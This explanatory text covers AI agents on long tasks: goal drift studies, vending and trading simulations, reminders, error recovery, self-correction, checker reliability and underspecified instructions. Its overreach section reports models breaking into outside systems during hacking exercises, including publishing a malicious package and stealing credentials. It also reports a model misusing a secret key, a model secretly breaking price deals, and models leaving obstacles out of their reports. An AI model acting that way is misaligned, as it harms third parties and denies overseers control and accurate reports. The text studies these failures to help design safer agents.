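An agent can justifiably change its plan without drifting from its goal. If it stops booking hotel rooms because the airport has reopened, it is still pursuing the same goal. A useful check is whether the person who gave the instruction would approve of the change if they knew what the agent knows. Messages that arrive during the job complicate this, because a new request may add to the original one or replace it. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that earlier models sometimes treated such a message as a new goal and lost track of the original request.

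An agent can also pursue a subgoal for its own sake. For example, an agent rebooking passengers has to answer their messages, but it might keep writing replies while available seats stay empty. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this intrinsification and study it as one route to goal drift. It is hard to spot because the subgoal was part of the job, and the agent's actions look right until the subgoal has served its purpose.

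Several things could make an agent drift from an instruction it can still read. The instruction becomes a tiny share of the text, since 200 tokens are less than 0.1% of a 250,000-token history. The model may also copy its own recent behaviour, as it did in the running-sum experiment, so that one favour to a frequent flyer makes the next more likely. And it may favour the passenger complaining in the latest message over the passengers who would lose their seats, because they haven't written.

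### Competing goals in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues tested these explanations with an agent that manages investments for a fictional company. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context, sets one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves only one of these goals, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following. Each step represents three months, and at each one the agent sees new prices and buys or sells.

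In the first experiment, the agent also read news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, over 30 steps. None of them told it to change its goal. The drift score compares the share of its budget that the agent put into the right stocks with the share in a run without any pressure:

drift = share invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and any negative result counts as zero.

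The researchers ran four models from 2024, each with 20 random seeds. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other completely, nearly eliminated the drift.

Some of the drift under the plain prompt may therefore have been a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction. A human manager might also compromise somewhat if the fund's stakeholders kept asking for lower emissions. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

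That defence doesn't apply to the second experiment, which always used the stronger prompt. The agent's goal was to reduce emissions, but as a step towards that goal it first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size. It then had ten steps to switch back. All four models drifted more after a longer money-making phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens, though under the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold.

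Failing to sell was generally the more common mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch, but it kept more of the old ones the longer the first phase had lasted, even though the prompt had told the agents to sell them. An agent can therefore miss its goal by failing to act, even when every action it takes appears to fit the goal.

To test whether length alone caused the drift, the researchers replaced the money-making phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Nearly every model drifted much less. They then kept the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with meaningless sentences. The more of these sentences the history contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, which suggests that they were copying their own past replies. This second result is tentative because most of the correlations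 behind it weren't statistically significant. Also, an agent that answers with nonsense has stopped working altogether, which is different from adopting another goal.

### Drift from another model's history

Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with seven models and variants from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps under pressure, their drift was practically zero.

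Menon and colleagues then gave these models a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and let them trade for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. Both tests used the same pressure, so the difference must come from the history.

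In a harder version, the history contained 32 steps of a temporary goal, followed by ten in which GPT-4o mini should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. Most of the others invested each new budget correctly but, like the 2024 models, didn't sell the old stocks.

A model's own history can have the same effect. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to reverse the goal, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old goal, while the thinking version switched. It is debatable whether this counts as drift, since the standard version was continuing to do what it had earlier been told to do. But it does show that a model can act consistently with its past and still fail to follow its current goal.

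Models that obeyed the system prompt in a direct conflict didn't reliably resist drift either. Menon and colleagues added a user message that openly contradicted the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among those that picked up GPT-4o mini's drift. A short test in which someone asks the agent to break its instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will behave after a long history of small departures from them.

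These experiments have at most a few dozen steps, with two goals that exclude each other. Most real jobs are longer and less clear-cut.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of the testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent only one goal but a long job. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices, has a subagent restock the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Each part is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, takes five to ten hours and uses about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens at a time, so it has to save anything older in notes or a database.

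The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person with no preparation did the task once, for five hours.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
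| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the human on average, and in its best run it detected that sales rose at weekends. In its worst run, it sold nothing. All the models had runs that failed, and the stronger ones differed mainly in how often this happened.

Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, and told the subagent to restock. The goods often came later in the day, so the subagent reported an error. The agent only had to wait or check again, but it usually got sidetracked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with a deadline that eventually shrank to one second. An o3-mini agent spent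 about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them.

These failures started as factual errors rather than changes of goal. They became closer to goal drift when the agent began to act as if its job were to handle the imagined emergency. Agents rarely recovered. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent, after hundreds of useless replies, checked the date on an old email, found that the goods had arrived and started selling again.

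Backlund and Petersson argue that the models didn't stop selling because their context filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its context on day 51 but kept selling until day 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

That figure is weak evidence because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its context filled up on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even this doesn't show that full memory caused the breakdowns, since a model that does more each day takes fewer days both to fill its context and to use up its messages. The memory experiment is more useful. GPT-4o mini did best with a memory of 10,000 tokens, worse with 30,000 and worst with 60,000, so a shortage of memory was probably not its main problem. This also fits the transcripts,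 where the mistaken delivery date was usually in a recent email that the agent could still read.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor to this test, which simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers and delays and again averages each model's score over five runs. In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. The conditions differ too much to compare this directly with the 2025 scores, but an agent that stopped working after a few weeks could hardly have reached that balance.

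Staying in business for a year is still a low standard. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines from a shared warehouse and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that ordered stock by fixed rules. Such a program can't drift, but the agents may have done worse because of poor planning as much as inconsistency.

### Plans, reminders, checklists and coordinators

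Writing a plan doesn't help much if the agent never returns to it. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never opened one. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its notes just as heavily and sold almost nothing. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may itself have helped Sonnet reason. Slightly better evidence supports keeping sound reasoning in the prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trading histories than when it continued its own, although most individual differences were not statistically significant.

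Restating the goal works well for a short time. Anthropic tested this while investigating an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked systems outside its assigned task. Researchers replayed the transcript from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
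| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A harness should therefore restate the goal at the end of the prompt in every call. For the storm agent, a 200-token reminder in each of 3,000 calls would add only 600,000 tokens if each reminder replaced the last. But a reminder can't correct a false belief about the situation. The Vending-Bench harness told agents to continue their mission whenever they stopped using their tools, and the Claude agent that had closed its business replied that there was no longer a mission to continue.

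Checklists should help most with things an agent leaves undone, such as the unsold stocks in the trading test. Menon and colleagues tried something close to a checklist item when they added to the system prompt that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. GPT-5 mini, which had struggled with the vaguer prompt, then followed the goal consistently, but most other models improved slightly or not at all. Spelling out a step seems to help a model that was unsure whether the step was required, but many of these models already knew the goal and still didn't carry it out. A program that checks each item, for instance by listing every passenger without a seat before the storm agent can close the job, would catch the omission in both cases.

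Developers can also have a separate agent set priorities and check the work. In the best-known trial, Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had AI agents run a real shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the shop lost money in the first phase and did better in the second, when it added new agent roles. It also got a newer model, revised instructions and more tools in that phase, so the trial doesn't show how much the new roles contributed. Dividing the work isn't enough, since every Vending-Bench agent had a subagent and broke down anyway. Because drift can be inherited, a coordinator that reads the worker's entire history may also pick up its mistakes. Giving the coordinator the original goal and the current state of the work instead would be safer.

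### Pursuing a task past its limits

An agent can also pursue its goal so firmly that it ignores the limits of the task. Claude Opus 5 won the vending competition partly by cheating. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it signed price agreements with its competitors while secretly charging less, and broke 11 agreements. It would still get a perfect score on a measure of goal drift, because it never stopped pursuing profit.

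The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built for this kind of failure after some of its earlier models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during very hard hacking exercises. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a piece of secret text, called the flag, from a target system. For the test, researchers chose the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in the surrounding test software, which was easier to break into but wasn't part of the assignment. A model passes if it leaves that software alone, however often it fails to get the original flag.

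Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's announcement. Sol's rate was 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, according to the system card. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of attempts, so it almost always failed without going beyond the target. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on copies of this test but had penalised cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and that training seems to have generalized.

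The result covers only two planted services in one kind of exercise, and Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the task was impossible on purpose. Other tests in the system card found more overreach. When a warning or an access restriction blocked its way in simulated office work, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises with simulated internet access and didn't say whether using the internet was allowed. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

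Clearer limits cut the rate by a factor of about 30. This fits OpenAI's explanation that misbehaviour in coding work usually comes from eagerness to finish and from assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications arrived twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it without permission to read Slack messages.

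Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines incidents in which four Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

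In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often called the internet a simulation. Its later experiments made that explanation less convincing. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they said 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. It was able to interpret the evidence correctly but discounted it during the task. This is also a good reason to use a separate checker that doesn't share the worker's history.

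The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from taking that route. A weakness of the replays is that they start from a history that already contains many steps towards the harmful action. The decline in the effect of reminders suggests that these earlier steps are part of the reason the model continues.

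An agent with no way to report failure can only keep trying to succeed. Some of these models did try to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of an error in the harness. It tried seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into another party's machine. In the incident with an internal research model, the target had shut down automatically. When Anthropic replayed that moment and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns every time.

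Later models do better, though not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer two did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. An automated tester was also deliberately trying to provoke the models. The figures are therefore better for comparing the models than for estimating how often they would do this in ordinary use.

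Drift and overreach can both happen because an agent's recent activity influences it more than an instruction from the start of the job. The agent can lose track of a limit stated once in the first prompt, just as it can lose track of a goal. If the storm agent's harness repeats only "get everyone home as early as possible", it reinforces the goal but not the limits. The reminder should also state that the agent may not move a passenger without consent or exceed its budget, and that it should stop and report when no permitted option remains.

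## Correcting course from feedback

An agent that keeps to its goal still has to change its actions when something unexpected happens. Suppose the storm agent lists 20 bookings to make for a tour group, and each seat has a 5% chance of going to someone else before the agent gets to it. If it works through the list without reading the results, the whole group gets seats only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it reads each result and looks for another flight when a booking fails, it has to handle one failure on average, which takes a few extra calls.

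The first approach follows a fixed plan, and the second adjusts after each result. A fixed plan uses fewer resources, and a person can check it in advance. It works well when nothing that happens along the way would change the next step, but this is rarely true of a long job that involves other people.

### Alternating reasoning and action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual pattern for adjusting to feedback. The model writes a thought, outputs an action, reads the result and writes another thought. Formally, the method adds all of language to the set of possible actions. A thought changes nothing in the environment and produces no result, but it becomes part of the text from which the model chooses its next action. For example, a thought can record that a search failed or that one part of the job is finished.

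The researchers tested this on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. In ALFWorld, a household game played in text, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of games and the best prompt without thoughts completed 45%. Without thoughts, the model lost track of what it had found. In one game, it saw that a sink had no pepper shaker in it but kept acting as if one were there.

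On questions answerable from Wikipedia, ReAct was slightly less accurate than reasoning without lookups (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of wrong answers, invented facts caused 56% of the failures of reasoning without lookups and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, including cases where the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and useless search results caused another 23%.

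*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test task, not on alternating thoughts with actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could lower performance. These results are a good reason to doubt that the pattern itself made PaLM a better planner. They matter less for current agents, because developers now train models to call tools instead of relying on a few examples in the prompt. An agent still has to read the results of its actions to respond to them, whether or not the thoughts help.

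### Noticing a failure

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice it, find its cause, undo the damage, try something different and know when to stop. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how often agents do all of this. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service and other tool-based tasks, restored the situation just after each error, and had 12 models continue from there. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases on its own and in 27% when the researchers explained the error and how to repair it.

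Full recovery was a demanding standard because the agent had to fix the error, leave everything else intact, finish the task and, in the customer-service tasks, tell the user about the mistake. The researchers proved that 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and couldn't find a fix for another 57. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, so the strongest current agents might do better.

Agents notice failures much more reliably when a tool returns an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran six smaller or older models on them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, such as a timeout, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the wrong-value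 trials, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

Some of those values may have been impossible to catch. If a tool reports four free seats when there are five, nothing in the result looks wrong, so the agent would need a second source to find the error. That may be why telling agents in the prompt to check every result made no difference. A harness could instead run a second query automatically, for instance by reading the reservation back after every booking.

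An agent's own mistakes often also produce no error message. In an example from Dokme and colleagues, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a success message, because the tool did what the agent requested. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites another benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

### Finding the cause

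A failure can show up long after the action that caused it. If a family misses a connection, the storm agent may have searched the wrong date, used an old timetable or trusted a wrong arrival time, and each cause needs a different fix. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested models on more than 10,000 cases in which agents make several tool calls at once. Even leading models struggled when an error spread over several turns or produced no error message.

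Locating the error isn't always enough either. In one group of SecondChance tasks with known fixes, telling models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, barely changed the results. Corrections rose from 10 to 70 in 228 runs when models were also told what the action had changed and how to reverse it.

By contrast, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a study of agents that write database queries, in which raw error messages helped about as much as more detailed feedback. The results probably differ because a failed query leaves the database unchanged, so the agent only has to write a better one, whereas after a wrong booking it also has to work out what it changed.

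### Undoing the damage

*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that having the model rethink its decision doesn't reverse what it has already done. The harness can save the state of the environment regularly and return to an earlier point when something goes wrong. But if it also deletes everything the agent has learned since then, the agent may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore restores the earlier state but keeps a short record of the lesson. This improved average performance on three long-task benchmarks, and *AgentRewind* (2026) also reports higher success rates from rewinding. Removing the failed steps from the history may help further by giving the model fewer of its own mistakes to imitate.

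A harness can rewind files and test databases, but it can't unsend a message to a passenger. The agent then has to compensate with a new action, such as a refund or a second message, which can also go wrong. In the same group of SecondChance tasks, open-weight models with repair instructions corrected the error in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them. A task's final score can also miss damage. In another group, 40 of 84 runs scored as successful left the original error in place, and in some of these a customer had still paid twice.

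An agent can charge a customer twice by retrying a payment after a timeout. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent assumes the payment failed and charges the customer again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such lost confirmations. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault, but with it they completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. When the harness retried after an error, 53% of trials ended with a duplicate action, so the retry rule contributed at least as much to the problem as the models did.

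The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label the software attaches to a request so the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. With keys, the success rate rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. But only three of the 12 services in the test supported them. For the others, an agent should check whether the payment went through before retrying.

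An agent can't correct an irreversible action afterwards, so it has to check before acting. For some errors, Dokme and colleagues could determine exactly when repair became impossible, and it was always at the wrong action itself. The agent can, for example, put a seat on hold before issuing the ticket, or show a person the message before sending it to 400 passengers.

### Trying something else and stopping

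The right response to a failure depends on its cause. Retrying makes sense after a temporary timeout if repeating the call would do no harm, but it is pointless when the tool no longer exists. After a fault, agents in Kraishan's tests called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, though rarely with identical inputs.

A new plan helps only if it avoids whatever made the old one fail. Kraishan compared reasoning models with versions of the same models, or closely related models, that didn't reason before answering. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often but noticed faults 9.3 points less often, and they were no better at recovering.

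Repeated failure is also evidence that a task may be impossible. Suppose the storm agent initially assigns a 50% chance that a route to Boston exists tonight, and each search has a 30% chance of finding a route if one exists. After five failed searches, the chance that a route exists is down to 14%, and after ten it is below 3%. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent. Ten nearly identical searches provide little evidence about routes that none of them covered, so the agent should vary its approach before it gives up.

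Developers usually impose a simpler limit. *Same Error, Different Recovery* mentions a Google tool that retries a failed call up to three times and advises the model on what to reconsider. Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps on one set of questions because longer attempts didn't improve the results. The program then switched to reasoning without lookups. Such limits prevent endless loops, but the failed hacking exercises showed that the agent also needs an acceptable way to stop.

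### Rereading and outside evidence

A model can also look for mistakes by rereading its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time struggled to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and their answers sometimes got worse after they tried to correct them.

Rereading can do harm because the model may change right answers as well as wrong ones. If a share *a* of its first answers is right, and it then fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, its new accuracy is:

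a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

If a model is 80% accurate and turns 2% of its right answers wrong when it revises, it has to fix more than 8% of its wrong answers to improve its accuracy. At 95% accuracy, it has to fix more than 38% of them. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective about which answers it changes.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained a model to improve on its first attempts. On a mathematics test, its second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the original model. It changed only 1.4% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 15.8% for the original, so most of the improvement over the original model came from leaving right answers unchanged.

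The researchers also trained a model to imitate examples of corrections. The model became good at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs but worse at correcting programs it had written itself. As with DAgger, the model needed practice on its own mistakes.

By 2025, models could correct more of the errors in their reasoning without special training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them while continuing the same answer. Even models not trained on long reasoning did this, which suggests that such training strengthens an existing ability. Kelly and colleagues found large gains from longer reasoning on mathematical and rule-following questions, which also suggests that the 2023 result no longer describes the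 best models.

The remaining limit has more to do with information than with reasoning ability. A model can find an arithmetic mistake by rereading because everything it needs is on the page. But if it has written that a flight has a free seat, rereading won't reveal that someone has just taken it. To catch such errors, the agent needs outside information, such as the result of a database query, a program's test results or an answer from a person.

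### When the check is wrong

Outside checks make mistakes too. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts at a task are right, and a checker passes all of those but also a share *w* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted work that is right is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7w)

If the checker passes no wrong attempts, all the accepted work is right. If it passes a tenth of them, 81% of the accepted work is right, and if it passes half, 46% is. Retrying until an attempt passes makes the agent more likely to have something to hand in, but it doesn't change these percentages.

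The same checker is much less useful on harder tasks:

| Share of wrong attempts that pass | Accepted work that is right, if 90% of attempts are right | If 30% are right | If 3% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99% | 81% | 24% |
| 50% | 95% | 46% | 6% |

A check that works well on routine bookings can therefore fail badly on the few that are very hard for the agent, even if the check itself is no worse.

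A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If 30% of attempts are right, and a checker passes all of those and a tenth of the wrong ones, 81% of the work it accepts is right. Also requiring approval from a second, independent checker with the same error rate raises that share to 98%. If both checkers pass the same wrong attempts, the share stays at 81%. Two copies of one model reading the same text are probably closer to this case.

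The calculation also assumes that wrong attempts don't become more likely to pass as the agent retries. An agent that sees why each attempt failed may learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, much as a model trained on a flawed score can learn to exploit its flaws.

### Late and noisy signals

When feedback arrives late, an agent can repeat a mistake many times before learning of it. If the storm agent gives passengers an invalid hotel code in one call out of ten, and the hotels don't complain until after 200 calls, 20 passengers will already have received a bad code. Delay can also lead an agent to correct the same problem repeatedly. A vending agent that finds its machine empty might order 50 cans, see that it is still empty the next morning and order 50 more. If delivery takes five days, it could order 250 cans before the first 50 arrive. It can avoid this by keeping a list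 of actions that haven't taken effect yet.

Other signals arrive on time but vary by chance. Suppose a machine sells an average of 20 cans a day, with the random variation typical of independent customers. If a lower price increases sales by 10%, the agent needs about 40 days at each price to distinguish the effect from chance at two standard errors. An agent that changes the price after every bad day will mostly react to noise.

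An agent should adjust slowly to late and noisy feedback but respond quickly to a clear error message. If it treats all feedback alike, it will either overreact to the noise or respond too slowly to the error. Some work, such as deciding whether to split up a family, may never produce a clear signal.

### Telling people about obstacles

People can correct an agent's course too, but only if they know what happened. Suppose someone asks an agent to update an airline's fares, and the file with the new fares is missing. The agent uses last month's file and reports that the job is done. If the agent had reported the missing file, the person could have supplied it in a minute. Without that information, they are likely to approve the wrong fares.

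OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, although they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, so part of the problem was what the models included in a report by default. The improvement doesn't show whether the models left out obstacles to look more successful or just wrote poor summaries, but the reader is equally misinformed either way.

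Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. He argues that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows as models improve. This concern is reasonable for reporting in particular, because the more work an agent does between reports, the less of it anyone can check directly.

A harness can make omissions less likely by keeping its own list of failed calls and comparing it with the agent's report. It would still miss silent mistakes. It also shouldn't forward every problem to a person. If the storm agent reported problems as often as Kraishan's agents did without a planted fault, that person would receive about 800 messages over 3,000 calls. A search that timed out and then worked can go in a log. If the agent can't find a seat for a passenger who is running out of medication,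 it should tell someone immediately.

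## Tasks whose requirements are not fully stated

A person can correct an agent's course when it reports an obstacle, but the problem often starts with the instruction. A task is underspecified if its instructions leave open something the result depends on. One example is the storm agent's instruction to get everyone home as soon as possible.

### What an instruction can leave out

The user may know the missing detail. A traveller who asks for a flight to Portland knows whether she means Oregon or Maine, and the agent can find out with one question.

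An instruction can also leave out a standard that any colleague would take for granted. Nobody tells a new clerk not to give a passenger in a wheelchair a 20-minute connection, or not to leave a ten-year-old alone in an airport overnight. There are thousands of such standards, and an agent can only ask about the ones it thinks of. For example, in hacking exercises that didn't mention internet access, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets that a careful human tester would have assumed were off limits.

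When an aim is open-ended, nobody can say in advance what would count as success. After the storm, the airline might ask the agent to work out how to handle the next one better. If the agent asks what "better" means, the manager may not know, because finding the answer is most of the job. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also come without instructions, but each has a fixed winning condition that a player can discover by experiment.

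### Asking, guessing and investigating

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. The agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose a wrong guess would waste four hours and asking a question would take fifteen minutes. If the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, it wastes 48 minutes on average, so the question is worth asking. The agent should guess only if its chance of being wrong is below about 6%.

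Long tasks usually leave several requirements unstated. Five independent guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, are all right only 33% of the time. If an agent loses the same four hours whether one guess is wrong or several are, it loses 2 hours and 41 minutes on average by guessing. Asking five separate questions would take 75 minutes, and asking them all in one message would probably take less.

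The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. Suppose that 80% of the time, a five-minute search of the traveller's past bookings shows which Portland she means, and the agent asks her only if the search fails. The average time is then 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for asking straight away.

The costs have to be compared in the same unit. If the four wasted hours are an agent's and cost $5 in computing, while the fifteen minutes are an engineer's and cost $25, the agent should guess. It should ask instead if the engineer would then have to find the mistake, or if the guess would lead to something irreversible, such as giving away the last seat. A wrong guess also does more damage as more work depends on it, so early questions are usually the most valuable. While the agent waits for a reply, it can work on parts of the job that the answer won't affect.

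In practice, p, the agent's chance of error, is the hardest number to estimate. An agent that estimates it at 5% when it is really 20% will expect to lose 12 minutes by not asking, decide not to ask, and lose 48 minutes on average.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often leave out details at first and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message.

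In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours, but the right answer is five.

The researchers ran 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction. When the instructions were split across several messages, scores were 39% lower on average than when the models got the complete instruction at the start. The models kept 95% of their original scores when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instructions hadn't lost much information.

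Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on each instruction. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could still do most of the tasks, but whether they succeeded in a given conversation depended heavily on chance.

The models tended to offer a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on that answer even after new facts contradicted it. This resembles self-conditioning, but reasoning didn't protect the models here as it had in the running-sum experiment. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were also a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

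Repeating all the earlier facts in every message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks only from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% when it received the complete instruction. Starting a new conversation with everything in one message should work much better, since GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the facts as a single list.

The simulated user revealed at most one fact at a time, so even a model that asked for everything at once had to wait for the rest. The experiment therefore measures how models handle missing information more than whether they ask at the right time. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may lose much less performance under these conditions.

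### Whether agents ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, directly tested the effect of asking questions. They used 500 problem reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real faults in Python projects and a program checks the repairs. GPT-4o made each report vaguer, often by removing error messages and pieces of code. Six models then worked under three conditions: with the full report, with only the vague one, and with the vague one plus a simulated user who could answer questions from the full report.

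Unless the prompt explicitly told them to ask, the agents guessed when they lacked essential details. Requiring them to ask raised their success rates by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the score it achieved with full reports, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The stronger models could therefore make good use of the answers they received.

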